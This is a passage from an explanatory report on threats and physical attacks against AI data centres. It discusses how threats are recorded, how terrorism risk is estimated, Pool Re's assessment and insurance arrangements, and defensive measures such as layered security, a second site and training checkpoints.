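Lubrano also describes a 26-year-old whom Italian police arrested in Rome on 3 April 2026 for allegedly preparing acts of terrorism inspired by the Unabomber. He ran an Instagram account with more than 200,000 followers, where he allegedly encouraged attacks on major institutions. Some people who advocate violence in public may also be planning it, as he allegedly was, but the reports don't connect him with a data centre.

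### What became of the threats

The largest published collection of threats comes from a CNN investigation in October 2026. Ynet's *האמריקאים יוצאים נגד ה-AI* reports that police in dozens of US communities responded to threats related to data centres more than 100 times in a year. About 70 cases involved alleged threats, intimidation or planned assaults. Almost none led to violence, and Ynet describes the shooting at Gibson's home as a rare exception.

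Even the exception, the Gibson shooting, may not have followed a threat, because nobody knows whether the gunman had made one. Tom's Hardware's *Officials nationwide face death threats and gunfire over AI data center projects* argues that incidents such as this show recent threats to be "more than idle". The shooting does show that local officials are in some danger, but not that the danger comes from the people sending threats.

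It would also be a mistake to conclude that people who make threats are harmless. Suppose that none of the people in 70 cases went on to attack anyone. The highest rate of violence that is still reasonably consistent with this result, using the usual 95% standard, is the value of p that solves

(1 − p)^70 = 0.05

The calculation gives about 4%. If that were the true rate, one threat in 25 would lead to an attack, which would be alarming. But the calculation wrongly assumes that the cases are a random sample and that the police did not affect the outcome.

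In February, during a dispute over a data centre in Troy, Illinois, a 33-year-old businessman suggested on Facebook that people should "just start shooting" those involved so that nobody would build it. Police arrested him the same day, and he now faces criminal charges. He said that his words had been taken out of context and that the council wasn't listening to the public. He was probably never going to shoot anyone, but because the police intervened, nobody can use his case to measure how often such comments lead to violence.

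Bomb threats at building sites are even harder to interpret. On 22 April someone left a handwritten note at an Amazon site in Manassas, Virginia, claiming bombs would go off within half an hour. The workers fled, and police found nothing. The same month, a similar note led thousands of workers to leave a site at Eagle Mountain, Utah, and it happened again a month later, according to the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal. Police found no suspects in the bomb-threat cases in Iowa, Maryland, Utah and Virginia. Ynet reports that the sheriff's office in Loudoun County, Virginia, recorded at least nine such threats in a year.

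The people who wrote these notes probably had some access to the sites. They might have been angry about data centres, but a worker who had a grudge against a contractor or wanted the afternoon off could also have written them. A program that collects posts from X and Reddit would not have found any of the notes. It would also have missed a written shooting threat in November that forced a partial evacuation of a data centre in Georgia, described in Fox 5 Atlanta's *Shooting threat forces evacuation at Fayetteville data center*. Police searched the campus and declared it safe.

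Many threats were aimed at people who had nothing to do with a data centre. In Tyrone Township, Michigan, officials received messages saying that they should be dismembered, though the township had no data centre project and had a moratorium on new ones. A clip had spread online of the officials refusing to say whether they had signed confidentiality agreements with a developer. Gliha and Freeman also describe a California construction company owner who received calls in the middle of the night because people thought his crew was building a data centre, though he says it was building houses.

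These mistakes make it harder to use threats to predict where an attack will take place. A viral video can make a town a target of abuse, whatever its council has decided. In Marshall, Michigan, police told councillors about a credible death threat ten days after the council had voted to pause new data centres, and it was unclear which side the sender was on. The mayor of Emporia, Kansas, said the threats there did not seem to come from local people.

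The charges that follow a threat are not a consistent measure either. In September a 59-year-old man in Lenoir, North Carolina, allegedly told two people in public that he was going to blow up a Google building. *Caldwell County Man Charged With False Bomb Report Connected To Google* (Eastwood, 2026) reports that police charged him with making a false bomb report, a felony that in this case depends on the claim that he knew there was no bomb. Early allegedly threatened to burn down a building and faced a terrorism charge. A database of terrorism charges would include Early but not the man in Lenoir, although both are accused mainly of something they said.

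### Why the record does not establish a trend

The table appears to show a steep rise, with three cases from 2007 to 2023 and eight from the start of 2024 to November 2026. The rate increased roughly fifteenfold, from about one case every six years to almost three a year.

But this comparison depends almost entirely on which cases the table includes. Lubrano mentions Individualists Tending Towards the Wild, an eco-extremist network that emerged in 2011, killed a nanotechnology scientist in Mexico and claimed 48 attacks before its activity declined. The table leaves these attacks out because they weren't aimed at data centres or AI. If it covered all anti-technology attacks, and most of the 48 took place before 2024, the earlier rate would also be about three a year and the fifteenfold rise would disappear. But the table would then also have to include recent attacks on Tesla dealerships,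 railways and phone masts, which nobody has fully counted.

Reporters also have a stronger reason to notice these cases now, because readers are interested in data centres. In 2015, a local newspaper might have described a damaged substation without checking which buildings it served. In 2026, a nearby data centre may end up in the headline, as it did in Mesa. Recorded attacks on AI infrastructure can therefore rise even when the number of damaged substations stays the same.

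Two attacks on power sites in Nevada show how hard it is to classify an attacker's motive. In one of them, a man rammed a car into a substation near Boulder City in February 2026 and then killed himself. Police found left-wing, right-wing, environmentalist and white supremacist books in his hotel room, according to CBS News' *Car-ramming incident at power substation near Las Vegas investigated as possible terrorism* (2026). The reports do not mention data centres. He had sent his mother a message calling himself a terrorist, so a relative again had more direct information than a stranger reading online posts would have had.

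The other man drove into a solar plant in 2023 and set fire to a transformer. KTNV's *Power plant attack near Las Vegas shows security vulnerabilities, echoes 2023 incident* reports that he wanted to send a message in support of clean energy and thought the plant belonged to Tesla. A researcher who classified the attack by its target would record his motive as hostility to solar power, almost the opposite of what he told investigators.

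Official statistics are too broad to show whether attacks have followed the threats. Lubrano cites figures from Europol, the European Union's police agency, which attributed 46% of terrorist attacks in 2023, including failed and foiled ones, to left-wing and anarchist extremists, 26% in 2024 and 36% in 2025. The percentages show no steady rise, but they cover attacks for every left-wing and anarchist cause, and they also depend on how often jihadists attack.

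The attacks of April 2026 came close together. They included the shooting in Indianapolis, the firebomb in San Francisco, and the 7 April attacks, claimed by anarchists, on a research building site in Pisa and on French electrical facilities that supply arms factories. Dawn reports no demonstrable ties between the attacks on AI figures, and Lubrano thinks separate people are converging on similar targets. One attacker could still have copied another. To find evidence of this, investigators would need to know whether one attacker had read about another before choosing a target, and they don't yet know who shot at Gibson's house.

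### What a proper test would need

To test whether attacks follow threats, researchers would have to collect both in the same way and include the places where nothing happened. They could start with every disputed data centre project in several states and record whether anyone threatened the site or the officials involved. They would then count attacks over the following year. The main result would be a relative risk:

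RR = (attacked projects among those threatened / all threatened projects) / (attacked projects among those not threatened / all projects not threatened)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 projects received threats and 300 did not. If attackers then struck two of the threatened projects and one of the others, the rates would be 2% and 0.33%, making an attack six times as likely at a threatened project (a relative risk of 6). If one of the two attacks on threatened projects had instead hit an unthreatened one, the rates would be 1% and 0.67%, and the relative risk would be 1.5. Researchers would need data on many more attacks, or from many more years, before they could trust the result.

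A huge campus near homes is likely to attract more protesters, threats and reporters than a small one on an industrial estate. If it also attracts more attackers, threats will appear to predict attacks even when the people making the threats never attack. To reduce this problem, researchers would have to compare projects with similar size, distance from homes and local opposition.

Researchers would have to write the rules for including a case before anyone looked at the numbers. They should record the target, the motive and the evidence for each separately, so that Mesa could count as an attack on a data centre's power supply without counting as an attack motivated by AI. They should also count the Amsterdam protest as one incident and record the number of arrests separately, because counting each arrest as an incident could make one protest outweigh all the arsons and shootings in the database.

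A relative risk for places would still not show whether the same people make threats and carry out attacks. Researchers would need police files for that, and they still would not know who was responsible in the unsolved cases. An easier first step would be to check in a year or two what had happened in each of the roughly 70 cases that CNN found. Researchers should separate the cases in which police made an arrest from those in which police only took a report, because the second group gives a better idea of what people do after making a threat when nobody stops them.

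## How the risk to a data centre is estimated

Attacks on data centres are too rare, and threats too unreliable, to show how much danger a particular site is in. Operators still have to decide how many guards to hire, and insurers have to decide what to charge. Governments, insurers and security consultants usually start by dividing the risk into parts they can estimate separately.

### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

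The Combating Terrorism Center's *Danger Zone* reviews more than 60 works on terrorism risk, which mostly define it in terms of threat, vulnerability and consequence. Threat is the chance that someone will attempt an attack. It depends on intent (whether anyone wants to attack) and capability (whether they could). Vulnerability is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and consequence is the loss if it does. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply:

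Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

If there is a 1% chance that someone will attack a site this year, a 20% chance that the attempt succeeds and a loss of $150 million if it does, the risk is $300,000 a year.

This method works well for floods. Engineers can use decades of records to estimate how often a river will reach a given height, then work out how likely the levee is to fail and what the water would destroy. The method works less well for sabotage, because attackers can look for the weakest target. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) concluded that the three parts were a suitable framework for thinking about terrorism, but that multiplying them was not an adequate way to calculate the risk. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, had already warned that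 the formula could lead governments to protect the wrong things.

Multiplying the parts gives the wrong risk when they depend on one another. If a site is well protected for half the year, when an attack would certainly fail, and poorly protected for the other half, when an attack would succeed 80% of the time, its average vulnerability is 40%. But a patient attacker would wait for the poorly protected months and succeed 80% of the time, so the formula would give only half the true risk.

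An attacker may also react to the estimate. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine experts who rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two, because the defender may be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they would probably fail. He chooses the third, so the two attacks the experts thought most likely never happen.

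The formula can mislead even if the attacker never sees the estimate. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, both sides think that an attack has a 30% chance of success on target A and a 60% chance on target B. A successful attack on either would kill a million people. The defender can protect one target heavily, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or protect both lightly, which cuts the deaths to 200,000 at whichever is attacked.

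Protecting both A and B can save more lives than protecting only B, even when B looks like the obvious target. Suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether an attack on B would work, and there is a 40% chance that he learns it would fail and switches to A. Protecting only B then saves 540,000 lives on average, while protecting both saves 576,000.

According to SecurityInfoWatch, Cox proposes instead that the defender predict the attacker's best response to each possible defence and choose a defence accordingly. This approach suits defence against a state or an anarchist network that could attack many places. It matters less for a man who is furious about one campus near his home, because he may not care about any other.

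### How to read Pool Re's assessment

Pool Re, the British terrorism reinsurer, has assessed the threat to UK data centres. It words its judgements using a scale from British intelligence analysis, in which each term stands for a range of probabilities. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) says that analysts prefer these terms to exact percentages, which would look more precise than their evidence allows.

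| Term | Official range | Range in Pool Re's text |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to about 5% | Less than 10% |
| Highly unlikely | About 10–20% | 10–24% |
| Unlikely | About 25–35% | 25–39% |
| Realistic possibility | About 40% to just under 50% | 40–54% |
| Likely | About 55–75% | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | About 80–90% | 76–90% |
| Almost certain | About 95% or more | More than 90% |

The small differences between the two columns rarely matter. A bigger problem is that readers may take "realistic possibility" to mean a small chance, when it means close to an even chance. Intelligence analysts can also depart from the official meanings, according to Dhami (2018).

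Pool Re's first judgement is that there is a realistic possibility that terrorists "could have the intent" to attack UK data centres, because the sites are critical national infrastructure and an attack could cause serious disruption. This judgement is about intent, so it does not mean that there is a 40–54% chance of an attack. Even the chance of intent is unclear, because "could" adds more uncertainty to "realistic possibility". The government's guidance warns analysts against words such as "might" for this reason.

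Pool Re also uses "realistic possibility" for the chance that non-violent activists could intend to protest at UK data centres. Protests against data centres are far more common than terrorist attacks on them, yet both received the same rating, so the percentage is a poor guide to frequency.

The second judgement is about method. Pool Re thinks it highly likely that any attack at present would come from an individual or small cell using simple means, such as arson. This likelihood applies only if an attack happens, so it doesn't show how likely an attack is. If "highly likely" is taken as 80%, the yearly chance of a simple attack would be 1 in 125 if the chance of any attack were 1 in 100, and 1 in 12,500 if it were 1 in 10,000.

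Pool Re also sees a realistic possibility that terrorists in Britain could be capable of a sophisticated attack, but thinks the police would have more opportunities to stop one because it is complicated to plan. The judgement on simple attacks therefore helps a site manager choose which kind of attack to prepare for, but not how much to spend.

Finally, Pool Re is almost certain that an attacker would prioritise disrupting or damaging the site over harming the people there. This judgement is about the attacker's aims, and a fire meant for the servers can still kill a technician. It covers only attacks at data centres, so the April 2026 attacks on the homes of a councillor and a chief executive do not contradict it.

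Pool Re considers right-wing extremists, left-wing extremists, anarchists and single-issue extremists the most likely attackers. It thinks Islamist terrorists are unlikely to be interested in data centres at present, because they prefer to kill large numbers of people.

None of these judgements gives the chance that terrorists will attack a particular data centre this year. The national threat level does not give it either, because it covers the whole country and every kind of target. Pool Re's *Annual Terrorism Threat Report 2025* (2026) gives that level as "substantial", meaning that an attack is likely.

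The assessment also lacks confidence ratings, which British analysts use to show how solid a judgement is. Without a rating, readers cannot tell whether an analyst arrived at 50% after weighing a great deal of conflicting evidence or because she had almost none. The Philadelphia police bulletin has the opposite problem. Its "medium confidence" describes the strength of the analysts' evidence but not how likely they thought an attack was.

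Pool Re stopped collecting information for its assessment on 26 January 2026, five weeks before the first Iranian strikes on Amazon's Gulf sites and ten weeks before the April attacks. Its list of past incidents also omits the November 2025 arson at the French AI campus, although that happened before the cut-off and supports what Pool Re says about small cells and damage to sites. The assessment still reasonably describes what a terrorist attack on a British data centre would probably look like, but it is out of date on how likely one is.

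### A worked example of expected loss

To decide whether a security measure is worth its cost, a manager needs the yearly probability that Pool Re doesn't provide. The basic calculation is:

Expected yearly loss = yearly chance of a successful attack × loss from the attack

In an invented example, a data centre has a 1 in 500 chance each year of an attack that would cause a $150 million loss, so its expected loss is $300,000 a year. A measure that cuts the chance by 40% is worth $120,000 a year, so the manager should not buy it if it costs $400,000 a year.

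| Yearly chance of a successful attack | Expected yearly loss | Yearly value of the measure | Worth $400,000 a year? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 | $30,000 | $12,000 | No |
| 1 in 500 | $300,000 | $120,000 | No |
| 1 in 50 | $3 million | $1.2 million | Yes |

If the chance is ten times higher, the measure is worth $1.2 million a year, well above its cost. It breaks even at a yearly chance of 1 in 150, so the manager needs to know whether her site's chance is above or below that, but she doesn't need an exact figure.

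She can estimate the other numbers more easily. Engineers can estimate the cost of a burnt building, and even if they are wrong by half, the answer changes much less than it does between the rows of the table. The estimated chance of an attack could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The National Research Council found that uncertainty by a factor of three to ten, or more, was common in mature assessments of natural and industrial hazards, for which analysts have far more data.

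Public records allow a rough check of the 1 in 500 figure. If it were the average for the world's 12,000 or so data centres, there would be about 24 successful attacks a year. Excluding wars and attacks that officials blame on governments, the known cases of actual or alleged damage to data centre sites from 2024 to November 2026 are a fire in Kathmandu, the French arson and the occupation in Amsterdam. Three cases in nearly three years is about one a year across all 12,000 or so sites. At that rate, the measure in the example would be worth only $5,000 a year.

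But the average includes thousands of small buildings that have drawn no opposition, and the count will miss incidents that companies never disclosed. A huge, bitterly disputed AI campus might face 100 times the average risk. Its yearly chance would then be 1 in 120, and the measure would be worth buying after all. Nobody has the data to say whether the right multiplier is 100, ten or one.

Brown and Cox suggest a way to decide without settling on one probability. The manager considers every probability consistent with what she knows and chooses the option with the smallest expected loss in the worst case. If her range runs from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 50, the worst-case expected loss without the measure is $3 million a year. With it, the loss is $1.8 million plus the $400,000 price, so she should buy it. If she thinks the chance can't be above 1 in 500, she should not buy it. The decision depends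 on the top of her range, which is also very hard to know.

A measure that works equally well but costs $10,000 a year is worth buying at any of the chances in the table. A measure that also limits the damage from accidents, which are much better documented, is often worth buying too. Swiss Re's *Insuring AI* (2026) cites a 15-year study in which fires made up 10.9% of loss events at data centres but 42.3% of the cost.

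### Losses the simple calculation misses

The $150 million in the example is one owner's loss from one attack. An attacker who hits several sites at once can do more damage than the sum of separate attacks, because each site may be the backup for another. Suppose an operator has two sites that back each other up, and loses $10 million if one fails but $200 million if both do. Someone who assesses each site separately will estimate the total loss at $20 million, which is $180 million too low. The strikes on Amazon's Gulf sites and on Yandex show that this danger is real in wartime, though it is much less likely with a lone arsonist.

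The cost of interrupting a training run is also easy to misjudge. Companies regularly save copies of a model during training, so an attack might destroy only a few hours of work if the copies survive. Waiting for the site to reopen could cost far more. If a campus has 200,000 chips and an hour on each is worth $2, losing a day costs $9.6 million and losing six months costs about $1.7 billion, more than 11 times the loss in the example. The company would lose much less if it could rent chips elsewhere.

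Neighbours may suffer from smoke and polluted water, or lose their electricity, as 45,000 homes in Berlin did in January 2026. The owner's risk estimate includes these losses only if the owner has to pay for them.

Amazon gave customers credits worth $150 million after the Gulf strikes, according to Moneywise's *Amazon lost $150 million when drones hit its gulf-state data centers*. A credit usually covers part of a customer's cloud bill, and may be much less than the sales a shop loses when its website is down. Some losses are hard to express in money. In September 2025, an accidental battery fire at a South Korean government data centre knocked out 647 public services, including emergency response, according to Swiss Re.

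An owner who considers only its own losses will therefore tend to buy less protection than the public would want. Counting everyone's losses would raise the $150 million figure, but the chance of an attack would remain just as uncertain.

### What other public assessments add

*Securing the Stack*, published in June 2026 by the American Security Project, a Washington think tank, judges that Americans are more likely than state-sponsored attackers to physically attack data centres in the United States. This fits the known American cases. Hostile states could still be the larger danger, since a rare attack by a state could do much more damage than several by individuals.

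The American Security Project also reports that 61% of professionals surveyed named physical security as a leading threat to US data centres, up from 40% in 2024. The rise shows that people in the industry are more worried, but they may be reacting to the same news as everyone else. As the think tank acknowledges, companies rarely report intrusions because no rule requires them to, so it is hard to check whether the professionals are right.

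Some assessments use scores instead of probabilities. The body that sets reliability standards for the North American electricity grid gave the threat from insiders a likelihood score of 3.75 and an impact score of 4.67, the highest in its assessment. These scores help officials decide what to deal with first, but a manager can't multiply them to work out how much to spend, because a likelihood score of 4 doesn't necessarily mean that something is twice as likely as a score of 2.

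The UK's national risk assessment uses yearly probabilities. Officials can include a risk if there is evidence of at least a 1-in-100,000 chance that it will happen in the next year, or on the basis of other credible evidence, according to a document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). The threshold is deliberately low because it only helps officials decide whether a danger belongs on a national list. If the attack in the worked example had a 1-in-100,000 chance of happening in a year, the expected loss would be $1,500 a year.

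### How insurers treat terrorism, war and sabotage

Insurers have to price the risk, but they divide it by cause. Standard commercial policies typically exclude terrorism and war, according to Lockton's *Physical damage and business interruption*, so companies buy specialist cover for sabotage and terrorism, for war, or for the broader category of political violence. Which policy covers a fire may therefore depend on who set it and why.

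In Britain, Pool Re backs the insurers that sell terrorism cover, and the Treasury backs Pool Re with an unlimited guarantee. Pool Re (2024) describes the cover as effectively "All-Risks", including some business losses without physical damage but excluding war. HM Treasury (2025) explained in a letter to Pool Re that the Treasury has a role in certifying whether an incident was an "act of terrorism". Insurance Business' *Pool Re* news page warns that if the Treasury refuses to certify a state-backed attack, the losses may be covered by neither Pool Re nor ordinary property insurance.

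American insurers must offer terrorism cover with most commercial property policies, though customers can decline it. The federal government shares very large losses under conditions described in the U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026). The Treasury Secretary must certify that the attacker was trying to coerce the public or influence the government, and the losses must be at least $5 million. The government pays only if insured losses from certified attacks exceed $200 million in a year. It then covers 80% of each insurer's losses above a deductible, and total payments by insurers and the government cannot exceed $100 billion.

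Few of the incidents in the public record would come close to triggering federal payments. The alleged attack on the substation in Mesa, Arizona, caused about $148,000 of damage. Even the $150 million attack in the worked example would not trigger payments by itself, and burning a campus only to hurt its owner might not meet the definition of terrorism. Private insurance could still pay, depending on the policy. The Treasury has never certified an attack, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002*. The programme expires at the end of 2027, but the House of Representatives voted 373 to 15 in June to extend it through 2034, Snape reports in *The hidden coverage gaps behind America’s terrorism backstop*.

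In the Lloyd's of London market, the standard definition used in war exclusions includes hostilities "whether war be declared or not", according to a presentation by Kilgour and Böhmer (2023). CPB Law's *Reinsurance Round Up September 2026* (2026) reports that an English court applied a war exclusion to the explosions that wrecked the Nord Stream gas pipelines in the Baltic Sea. The court dismissed the owner's €580 million claim without having to decide who was responsible. An insurer could make a similar argument if a saboteur working for a country at war damaged a data centre, even if nobody identified the saboteur.

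The price of war insurance is perhaps the closest thing to a public estimate of the yearly chance of an attack. Before the Iran war, $100 million of war and terrorism cover in the Middle East cost $250,000 a year. By 2 April 2026 it cost $5 million, according to the insurance broker Aon (cited in Hoffman, 2026, *The cost of ‘war insurance’ in the Gulf has risen 1,900%*). If every claim were for the full amount and insurers only broke even, those prices would imply a yearly chance of attack of 1 in 400 before the war and 1 in 20 afterwards.

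The true chance of a total loss was probably lower, because insurers add a margin for costs, profit and uncertainty, and many attacks destroy only part of a site. Cover also became scarce. Aon said developers could buy up to $3 billion of it for one property before the war, but perhaps only $100 million by April. Still, the twentyfold rise shows that the least certain number in the calculation can change quickly.

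Large AI campuses are difficult to insure even in peacetime. S&P Global estimates in *Data Centers Offer A Hyperscale Pool Of Insurable Risks* that the insurable value is $20 billion to $30 billion per location, and it expects insurers to be unable to cover all of it. Aon's insurance programme for data centres offers $5 billion of cover, according to Benyon in the trade magazine Global Reinsurance. Lenders often want cover for the full construction cost, although the worst loss that insurers consider probable is much smaller.

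Insurers also worry about how much they could lose in a single event. Swiss Re notes that developers sometimes insure the building, the equipment and the power plant separately. An insurer could sell all three policies without realising that one fire might lead to claims on all of them.

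## How data centres are protected and who is responsible

Data centre operators try to prevent attacks and keep services running if a building is damaged. They use several layers of protection so that one broken lock or missed alarm isn't enough for an attack to succeed. Insurance can pay for fire damage, but it doesn't prevent arson or maintain service during rebuilding. Operators control their own sites but depend on utilities, police and governments for much of the infrastructure and security beyond them.

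### How the layers work together

The National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) is the part of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, that advises organisations on physical security. NPSA's *Data centre physical perimeter and building risks for owners* (2023) gives operators one model for attacks by force and another for secret attacks.

Against force, an operator should deter, detect and delay. Visible security may persuade an attacker not to try. If he tries anyway, staff need to notice him early, and barriers need to slow him down until someone can stop him. Delay is useful only because it gives responders time:

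Time the barriers hold after detection > time responders need to arrive

Suppose police would reach a site 12 minutes after the first alarm, and the barriers would delay an intruder for eight of those minutes. He would have four minutes inside before anyone arrived. The operator could reduce that time by adding stronger barriers, detecting him sooner or arranging a faster response. A barrier he gets through before anyone notices him does not count towards the eight minutes.

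Someone who secretly copies data usually needs to remain unnoticed, so detecting him may be enough to stop him, but an arsonist may not care that a camera has recorded him as long as he starts the fire. For secret attacks, NPSA therefore emphasises detection more than delay. It also recommends placing barriers and access controls as close as possible to what the operator is protecting, which limits what a dishonest employee can reach as well.

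Response and recovery are the last layers of protection. Guards, police and firefighters limit the damage, then engineers restore the service using spare equipment, backups or another site. Recovery is the only layer that helps against every cause of failure, including accidents.

Published standards turn these principles into requirements auditors can check. TIA-942, from the US Telecommunications Industry Association, rates data centres from 1 to 4 and covers power, cooling, fire safety and physical security. Under the international ISO/IEC 22237 series, operators divide a site into zones and protect the inner ones more strongly. Such ratings mostly describe how well a site would cope with breakdowns and ordinary intruders, so a high rating does not mean a building could survive a military attack.

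US substations have their own security standard, CIP-014, which regulators ordered after the 2013 shooting at the Metcalf substation. It requires grid companies to identify the substations whose loss could destabilise the wider network and to have an outside party check the list. The companies must also assess the threats to those substations and write a security plan. The standard is meant to protect the grid rather than any one customer, so a data centre operator still needs to ask its utility what protection its own supply has.

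NPSA also wrote a broader guide, *Data centre security* (2023), with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber-defence agency. In it, the agencies judge physical or cyber attacks meant to disrupt services less likely than attacks meant to steal or corrupt data. The guide predates the strikes on Amazon and Yandex, but this judgement may well remain true for sites far from a war.

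*UK's NCSC and CPNI offer data center security guidance*, an article in the trade publication Data Center Dynamics, suggests that experienced operators would find the guidance too general to be very useful. That criticism is fair for a company like Amazon, but the guidance may help a small operator that has never listed its critical equipment or considered who would respond to an alarm at night.

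A written plan is also little evidence that the protection works. Harris (2025), in *Are we treating data centres like CNI*, argues that British operators should test fences and doors as rigorously as they test their networks. He is a partner in a security consultancy and would benefit if they did. Still, most companies would not trust a backup that nobody had ever restored, and they have no more reason to trust an untested alarm.

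### What a second site adds

An operator can make a service much more reliable by running it from two sites. If each site is down 0.1% of the time, or nearly nine hours a year, and their failures are independent, the chance that both are down at a given moment is

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

That is 0.0001% of the time, or about 32 seconds a year.

The calculation fails if one event can disable both sites. Engineers often allow for this by assigning a share of each site's downtime, β, to causes that affect both. If each site is down a fraction p of the time, then

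P(both down) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If only a tenth of the downtime has a shared cause, both sites are down at the same time for about 53 minutes a year, roughly 100 times as long as if their failures were independent. Almost all of that time comes from the shared causes, so the operator would gain very little from making each site more reliable separately. It would gain more from finding out what the sites have in common, such as a power source, a fibre route or a software update.

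Placing data centres far apart prevents some events from damaging more than one of them. In March 2021 a fire broke out at the French company OVHcloud's campus in Strasbourg, where four data centres stood close together. It destroyed one and damaged another, and the company told its clients to activate their disaster-recovery plans.

Data centres that are far apart can still fail together if they share a cause of failure. According to NPSA and the NCSC, one misconfigured piece of networking equipment cut the connections between Meta's data centres in October 2021 and took Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp offline worldwide for more than six hours. Engineers had to visit the sites in person to fix it. A coordinated attack can also cause sites to fail together, and is more troublesome because an attacker can look for what two sites have in common.

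The surviving site also needs enough spare capacity. If two equal sites each run at 60% of capacity and one fails, the other faces demand equal to 120% of its capacity, so about one request in six gets no answer. To avoid this, the operator would have to run each site at no more than half its capacity, which is expensive when chips are scarce. It could instead decide in advance which customers to serve first, perhaps a hospital before someone generating images for fun.

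The American Security Project says a fully fault-tolerant design duplicates the whole system, including power, cooling and AI hardware. It also reports that only about 1% of data centre capacity is available. A company without its own spare site may therefore be unable to rent one in an emergency, especially if other customers of the damaged site are also looking for space.

Even a company with a spare site may have trouble switching to it. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) reports that companies have had few real-world opportunities to practise this switch, called failover. Engineers may be reluctant to cause a small outage on purpose to test it. But a planned test at a quiet time lets them find and fix problems, such as a missing password or an outdated copy of the data, before they have to rely on the second site.

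### What a training run can recover

A second site is much less useful for backing up a large training run than for handling users' requests. To back up the run, a company would need a second campus, costing perhaps tens of billions of dollars, and would have to either repeat the same calculations there or keep it idle as a spare. It would almost certainly prefer to train something else there.

To recover from failures, companies rely on checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Each contains the model's parameters, the internal state of the algorithm that adjusts them, and a record of how far training has progressed through the data. After a failure, engineers load the latest checkpoint onto working machines and repeat only the calculations made since it was saved.

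*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on up to 16,384 chips, or about one every three hours. Meta still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. Bloomberg Government's statement that even the slightest disruption can have long-term consequences for training is therefore probably too strong. However, Meta's engineers were replacing faulty parts in a working data centre, which is much easier than replacing a whole data centre.

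Suppose a fire closes the campus 60 days into a 90-day training run. If the company sends a checkpoint to another site every six hours, it loses at most six hours of computation. But if the only available replacement site has a third of the capacity, the remaining 30 days of work will take 90 days, and the model will be about two months late. If every checkpoint was in the burnt building, the company has to start again, which will take 270 days at the smaller site.

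The extra copies also increase the risk of theft, because each additional site is one more place to steal a checkpoint from, and a stolen checkpoint may provide most of the value of the finished model. When deciding how many copies to keep, an operator has to balance the risk of losing them all in a fire against the risk that spies will steal one. Encrypting the copies and keeping the keys elsewhere reduces this conflict, but the operator then has to make sure that the fire can't destroy the keys.

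### Workers, building sites and people's homes

Fences don't stop people with valid passes, such as the displaced workers and disenchanted researchers Veilleux-Lepage describes. According to the American Security Project, no federal rule requires background checks for everyone with access to an AI data centre. Federal agencies' cloud systems have their own security requirements, but most private infrastructure falls under a mix of state laws, industry rules and voluntary guidelines.

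The think tank also reports that breaches by insiders are five times as frequent as those by outsiders. It cites IBM's annual study of data breaches, so the figure is of little use for estimating how often employees set fires or break machines. Employees who copy customer lists may have very little in common with those who wreck cooling systems.

Background checks can reveal a false identity or a recent conviction for arson. They are much worse at predicting whether an electrician will turn to sabotage after a pay dispute next year. Few of the attackers in the Secret Service study had been arrested for violence, so a clean record is weak evidence that someone poses no threat. Strict checks may also exclude people with old, irrelevant convictions from some of the few jobs a data centre brings to a town.

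Operators usually gain more by limiting what each person can do. They can give a cooling technician access only to the rooms he works in, require two people for the most consequential tasks and cancel passes on the day someone leaves. The *Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* (2020), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), also encourages organisations to help troubled employees before they harm anyone. Workers are more likely to report a worrying colleague if they expect the company to talk to him rather than fire him. The reporting channel should also accept safety complaints, or the company may start treating whistleblowers as saboteurs.

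Construction sites are harder to control because hundreds of workers from different firms may come and go each week. They also need protection, as the arson in Meudon and the occupation in Amsterdam showed. NPSA warns that mistakes during design and construction can weaken security long after a site opens. It advises operators to share sensitive designs only with people who need them and to talk to planning officials early so that such details don't appear on public websites.

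This advice can conflict with residents' need to know how much water and electricity the site will use, how loud it will be and what its generators will emit. The Counter Extremism Project recommends publishing energy and water demands and giving residents a real chance to object. Planners can follow both pieces of advice by keeping security details, such as alarm plans, confidential and publishing the information residents need. Developers who keep everything confidential may anger the people whose cooperation they need.

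Equipment also needs protection before it reaches the site. The American Security Project points out that operators buy many of their control systems from a small number of suppliers, whose supply chains are hard to inspect. Buying from several suppliers reduces the chance that one tampered product or one disrupted factory affects every building, but it also gives the operator more products to test and maintain. Keeping spares of parts that take a long time to deliver can shorten an outage, whatever its cause.

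Officials and staff may need protection far from the data centre. A company can pay for guards at its chief executive's house, but the councillor who voted for its project may have only the local police. Since January 2025, US federal election rules have let members of Congress and congressional candidates pay for some security with campaign money, but they don't cover councillors, who depend on state and local rules. A town can still help cheaply by giving officials one police contact for threats, keeping their home addresses out of council papers and checking on them after a bitter vote.

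### Drills and drones

Police1's article asks whether anyone has spoken to the police chief before a data centre opens. A company's security plan may list its own managers and guards but leave out how police will enter the site, which neighbouring forces will help and who will speak to the public. Firefighters also need to know what hazards are inside before they arrive.

After a suspicious fire, engineers want to replace damaged equipment quickly, while detectives want everyone to leave it alone. If the two groups don't discuss this until after the fire, they will probably lose either time or evidence. They could agree in advance that engineers may restart undamaged areas while investigators photograph and remove items from the rest.

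Mike Chapman, the sheriff of Loudoun County, Virginia, wants operators, police, firefighters and national security agencies to agree on such procedures and practise them. One of his tests is whether dispatchers "can reach the right person at 2 a.m." He also wants someone to take responsibility for fixing each problem by a deadline. This is good advice for any emergency, so a town could justify the drills even if it thought sabotage very unlikely.

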